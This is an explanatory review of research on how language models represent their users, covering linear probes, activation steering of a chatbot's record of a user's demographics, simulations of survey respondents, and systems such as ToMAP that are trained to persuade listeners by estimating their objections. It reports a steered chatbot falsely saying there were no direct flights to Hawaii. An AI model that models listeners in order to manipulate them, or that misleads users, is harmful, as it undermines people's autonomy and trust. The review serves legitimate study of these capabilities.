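A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates the list in a series of layers. A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting one fact from that list. Researchers can use a probe to test whether a chatbot keeps track of a user's age, for example.

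1. They run the model on conversations with users whose ages they know, and record the activation *h* at a fixed point, such as the end of the user's last message.
2. They fit a classifier, which multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability: *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)). Training adjusts the weights *w* until *p* is high for users over 64 and low for everyone else.
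3. They test the classifier on conversations it hasn't seen.
4. In another conversation, they replace *h* with *h* + *Nv*, where *v* is a direction associated with older users and *N* sets how far to push. The text stays the same, so any change in the model's reply comes from the push.

The first three steps show only that the probe can recover the user's age. Suppose Ruth mentions her grandchildren. The model has to keep track of that word to follow the conversation, and a probe can learn that people who mention grandchildren are usually older. The probe, rather than the model, would then be inferring her age. *Not One Belief* (2026), which uses probes to study how models' answers hold up when users reply, similarly warns that a probe can learn the task itself. Even if the model does represent Ruth's age, it may not use that information when writing to her.

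The fourth step tests whether the model uses the information, but it can mislead too. A push toward "older" might make the model write about pensions no matter whom it is talking to. Researchers could check this by having Ruth ask for birthday present ideas for her grandson. If the push changed only the model's record of Ruth, the suggestions should still suit a child.

### Changing a chatbot's record of its user

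Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) carried out all four steps on a chatbot in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta whose activations contain 5,120 numbers, and looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable set of real conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to write 13,900, instructing the models, for example, to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender.

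The best probes correctly classified about 94% to 98% of new conversations from this set. With 19 real users, most of them students or researchers, accuracy averaged 78% for age, gender and education after six turns. The invented users may have been easier to classify because the models wrote them to fit their labels.

To test whether the chatbot used these attributes, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, once with its activations pushed toward one value, such as male, and once toward the opposite value, such as female. GPT-4 then judged which answer went with which value. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, while guessing would be right for 50%.

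Those results came from a second set of probes, which the researchers trained at the end of the user's message. The original probes, trained after an added sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is" or the equivalent for another attribute, identified the attributes slightly more accurately, but pushing along their directions worked for only 80% to 93% of the questions. So the direction that best identifies an attribute isn't always the one that most affects the model's behavior.

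Some of the changes were unwelcome. After the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. A man who had given no information about his gender got suggestions for dresses while the probe classified him as female, so the probe seems to have correctly detected what the chatbot assumed about him.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can infer group memberships from a conversation and adjust its replies to them, so withholding a demographic profile doesn't stop a model from generalizing about its listener. The chatbot may also have represented something more individual, but the researchers looked only for these four attributes. They measured whether the advice changed, not whether it persuaded anyone.

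### Probes for persuasion and for what a user wants

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect whether persuasion had succeeded in a conversation, the listener's personality, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The test conversations included some between AI agents and some in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

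The first probe could detect when a listener refused. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply when the listener said they chose their own charities, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" The probe was most accurate around the middle of the charity conversations, when listeners usually said whether they would give. It seems to have detected listeners expressing a decision, which is easier than detecting what would change their minds.

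The personality results were mixed, and neither the probes nor two models that the researchers asked directly did best on every trait. Low estimated agreeableness helped identify listeners who refused to donate, but refusing may be what made them sound disagreeable. Persuaders also used emotional appeals more often with listeners whom the probes rated as extraverted. The researchers suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to such appeals, but the correlation doesn't measure whether the appeals worked.

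Jaipersaud and colleagues took the activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that read the transcripts but took no part in the conversations. They therefore measured what a model could infer about a listener from the transcripts. Their results can't show what the persuader represented about the listener, or whether it used that information to choose an argument.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) probes language models for an individual user's preferences among flights. It compares the models with a Bayesian assistant, a program that assigns probabilities to the preferences a user might have and updates them as evidence arrives, much as we did for Ruth's distrust of government. The probes recovered estimates consistent with the assistant's. The paper also notes that a model with incorrect beliefs about the user can make the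 same choices as one with correct beliefs.

These models were trained for the task, and a preference for a certain kind of flight is simpler than a belief about how a government will spend money. A probe for beliefs might also confuse what the listener believes with what the model treats as true. *Not One Belief* cites a study in which one model's assertion shifted another model's representation of whether a proposition was true. If Ruth says that the government wastes money, her statement might cause a similar shift, and a probe for "Ruth believes this" might be detecting that shift instead of her belief. Researchers would have to test the probe on listeners who state things the model still represents as false, just as the false-belief task separates what Sally thinks from where the toy is.

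They would also have to test it at different points in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that a probe might work at the first turn and fail at the tenth.

### Predicting people from demographics or their own words

Another approach is to ask a model to answer questions as a particular person would, then compare its answers with that person's. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 adults in the United States in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for two hours about their life and opinions, and also completed surveys and experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

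The table shows how often different methods correctly predicted a participant's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. When the researchers gave the model survey answers, they left out the answers it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
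| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts predicted people's answers barely better than assuming that everyone would give the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

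Predictions from demographics were less accurate mainly because demographics contain too little information about a person, rather than because the model couldn't use it. Even after Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached only 62.2% accuracy with demographics, compared with 75.2% with interviews and surveys. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

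The interviews directly contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school probably had no workplace supervisor. This inference is about an individual but relies on a generalization about students. As Westra argued about stereotypes, knowing about groups can be part of working out what someone thinks.

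These comparisons also improve on the earlier test by Zhong and colleagues, which gave models only demographic profiles. Simulations based on participants' short self-descriptions agreed with a demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more than with the participant. Simulations based on the interview and survey agreed with the participant 3.6 points more than with the demographic prediction, which suggests that the model could match people where they departed from the stereotype if it had enough of their own words.

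*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses a similar design to study attitudes to retirement. It simulates the same people twice, once from seven demographic facts and once from their answers to about 175 survey questions, so that neither set does better just because its members were easier to predict.

Predicting people's answers is only part of what a persuader needs. In economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone, the interview and survey answers didn't make Claude's predictions more accurate. Its average error with them was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 from demographics and 0.28 from assuming that everyone made the average choice. A model may be able to predict what Ruth says about a carbon tax but not what she would pay to support one.

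The survey results help explain why profiles added so little in the large political experiments. They make it less likely, at least for recent models, that the cause was an inability to make good use of what people write about themselves, although a two-hour interview contains much more information than a few written reasons. The other explanations, that people respond alike or that the model already covers most of their concerns, become somewhat more plausible.

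### Caricature in demographic prompts

Demographic prompts also distort the differences between people. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, answers based on demographics had only 70% of the standard deviation of real answers. They were also much too closely tied to political ideology, with an average correlation between ideology and other attitudes of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. The simulated Republicans and Democrats were therefore more alike within each party, and further apart from each other, than real ones. Someone like Ruth, a Republican who may want stricter government supervision, would be rarer in the simulation than in reality.

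Adding the interview and survey answers reduced the caricature but didn't remove it. The variation rose to 87% of its real level, and the correlation fell to 0.38.

The simulated people also overreacted to experiments. The researchers repeated five published experiments with both the participants and the simulations. The median ratio of simulated to real effects was 8.2 for the demographic simulations and 4.9 for those that used interviews and surveys. These figures are unreliable because there were only five experiments, and one had a real effect close to zero, which makes its ratio unstable. But the direction of the error matters, because a persuader that imagined its listeners this way would give too much weight to their party and expect too much from tailoring.

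This fits one of Hackenburg and Margetts's suggestions about why correct profiles didn't improve GPT-4's political messages. But the amount of caricature depends on the model. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which is older than Claude Opus 5.5, hardly reduced the variation between people in demographic simulations, so we can't assume GPT-4 made the same errors as Claude.

### Following a listener who changes their mind

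A persuader also has to keep its picture of the listener up to date. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 525 written dialogues in which one character persuades another to do something, such as join a tour of a botanical garden. Eight models, none newer than 2024, answered multiple-choice questions about what the characters wanted, believed and intended at each turn. Three graduate students provided the human comparison.

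GPT-4o correctly identified what the persuader wanted, which doesn't change during the dialogue, 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for people. Its accuracy fell to 50.1% on whether the listener was currently likely to go along with the persuader, compared with 84.6% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Models made many of these errors midway through the dialogue, when listeners were hesitating. GPT-4o got every question of this kind right in 19% of dialogues, compared with 61% for people.

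Instructing GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on individual questions to 68.7%, but lowered the share of dialogues in which it made no errors to 7%.

Yu and colleagues' results show that the models they tested tracked a listener's changing wishes less well than people did, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that current models don't perform genuine theory-of-mind reasoning. AI also wrote the dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3 supplied most of the correct answers about the listener's wishes after the researchers annotated a sample. The test therefore measures how well one model's interpretation of an invented listener agrees with another's. Even a high score would have been weak evidence that a model could persuade, because the models only read the dialogues and didn't try to persuade anyone. When they predicted the persuader's next strategy, the correct answer was the one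 used in the dialogue, which wasn't necessarily the most likely to work.

### Giving a persuader estimates of the listener's attitudes

If models don't reliably track a listener by themselves, developers can add a component that does. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) built a persuader with such a component from small open models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

Before each turn, the persuader receives three objections the listener might have, with estimates of how far the listener agrees with each. The persuader generates the objections itself, and a separate classifier estimates the listener's agreement from the conversation, on a five-step scale. If the claim is that the United States doesn't need a vice president, the classifier might estimate that the listener strongly agrees that a vice president is needed to take over in an emergency, but is neutral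 about the value of a deciding vote in the Senate.

The researchers trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. To calculate the reward, they measured the listener's agreement from 0 to 1 before and after each exchange, then divided any increase by the initial gap to full agreement. An increase from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore earns a reward of 0.33, while an equal increase from 0.75 to 1 earns a reward of 1.

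All the listeners were language models too. The table shows how far the persuader built from Qwen2.5 3B moved three of them toward its position, in percentage points of agreement. We calculated the averages from the results for three sets of topics.

| AI listener | Untrained persuader | Trained without attitude estimates | Trained with objections and attitude estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (the listener used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
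| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Across all three listeners, the full system averaged 17.5 points and GPT-4o averaged 12.5, a difference the article reports as a 39.4% gain. But the system trained without the estimates averaged 14.6. The full system's additional gain came from the training listener and Phi-4, and against Phi-4 it did hardly better than the untrained persuader. When the researchers started from Llama 3.2 3B, training alone raised the average from 12.4 to 21.8, and adding the objections and estimates raised it to 24.4.

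Han and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system and measured the effect on the training listener. A persuader trained with the objections but no attitude estimates averaged only 11.9 points, so knowing possible objections was not enough. A persuader also needed training to benefit much from the estimates. Adding them to the untrained Qwen persuader made no difference, and adding them to GPT-4o improved its result by just 1.5 points. Like o3's games with hidden and revealed values, these results suggest that having information about a listener is separate from being able to use it.

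Replacing the classifier's estimates of the listener's attitudes with the listener's actual answers raised persuasion only from 19.2 to 19.4 points, even though the classifier chose the right step on the five-step scale about 60% of the time. Rough estimates may be good enough, or any ranking of objections, accurate or not, may help the persuader focus. Giving the persuader attitudes from a different conversation, like giving it a false profile, would separate these explanations, but the reported versions don't include that test.

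It is also unclear how specific these estimates were to the individual listener. Every training conversation used the same listener, Qwen2.5 7B, with the same instructions. The classifier might have learned how that model usually responds to certain objections, which would be closer to generalizing about a group than to tracking one listener's beliefs. The lack of a gain against Llama 3.1 fits this possibility.

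People took part only as judges. They read 100 of the conversations and inferred the listener's final attitude, matching the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings reasonably described what the AI listeners wrote, but not that the same arguments would persuade people. In an earlier comparison, AI listeners responded more strongly to personalization than people did.

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a related system that reasons about the listener's desires, then their beliefs, and then which strategy to use. The researchers report that this made models more persuasive in interactive tests, but say they haven't yet validated it in a fully deployed system.

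### Altering a persuader's record of a human listener

The evidence for group-level representation is the most direct, because when Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's record of its user's demographics, its answers changed too. The caricatures in demographic simulations also fit a model that relies heavily on groups. The interview simulations and the flight study favor individual representation, but the interview simulations used a great deal of information that researchers supplied about each person, and the flight study used models trained for the task. Neither shows that an ordinary chatbot tracks what a listener believes while trying to persuade them.

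To test whether personalized persuasion depends on modeling the listener's mind, researchers would need to alter the persuader's representation of what a human listener believes and measure how far the listener's opinion moves. Chen and colleagues altered a model's representation of its user but didn't study persuasion. Jaipersaud and colleagues studied persuasive conversations, but only used probes to read them. Han and colleagues changed what a persuader knew about its listeners, but those listeners were also models.

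MindGames would suit this experiment better than an ordinary political conversation, because success in it depends on choosing facts that suit the listener's values. If a whole profile adds only 0.43 points in a political conversation, altering one belief would probably have an effect too small to detect. Suppose a MindGames listener says that she likes fast technological development, and the researchers then push the persuader's record of her toward "dislikes fast development". A persuader that relies on the record should stop telling her that its proposal speeds up development, and should win less often. A push of the same size in a random direction, or a change to her recorded age, should reduce its win rate less.

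A negative result would be harder to interpret. The listener's statement would remain in the conversation, so the persuader could recover from it the value that the researchers had altered. Chen and colleagues repeated their push throughout each reply, which might reduce this problem. The probe could also have found a direction that the persuader doesn't use. Outside researchers would be limited to open models, since they can't alter the activations of o3 or the other closed models that have persuaded people most successfully.
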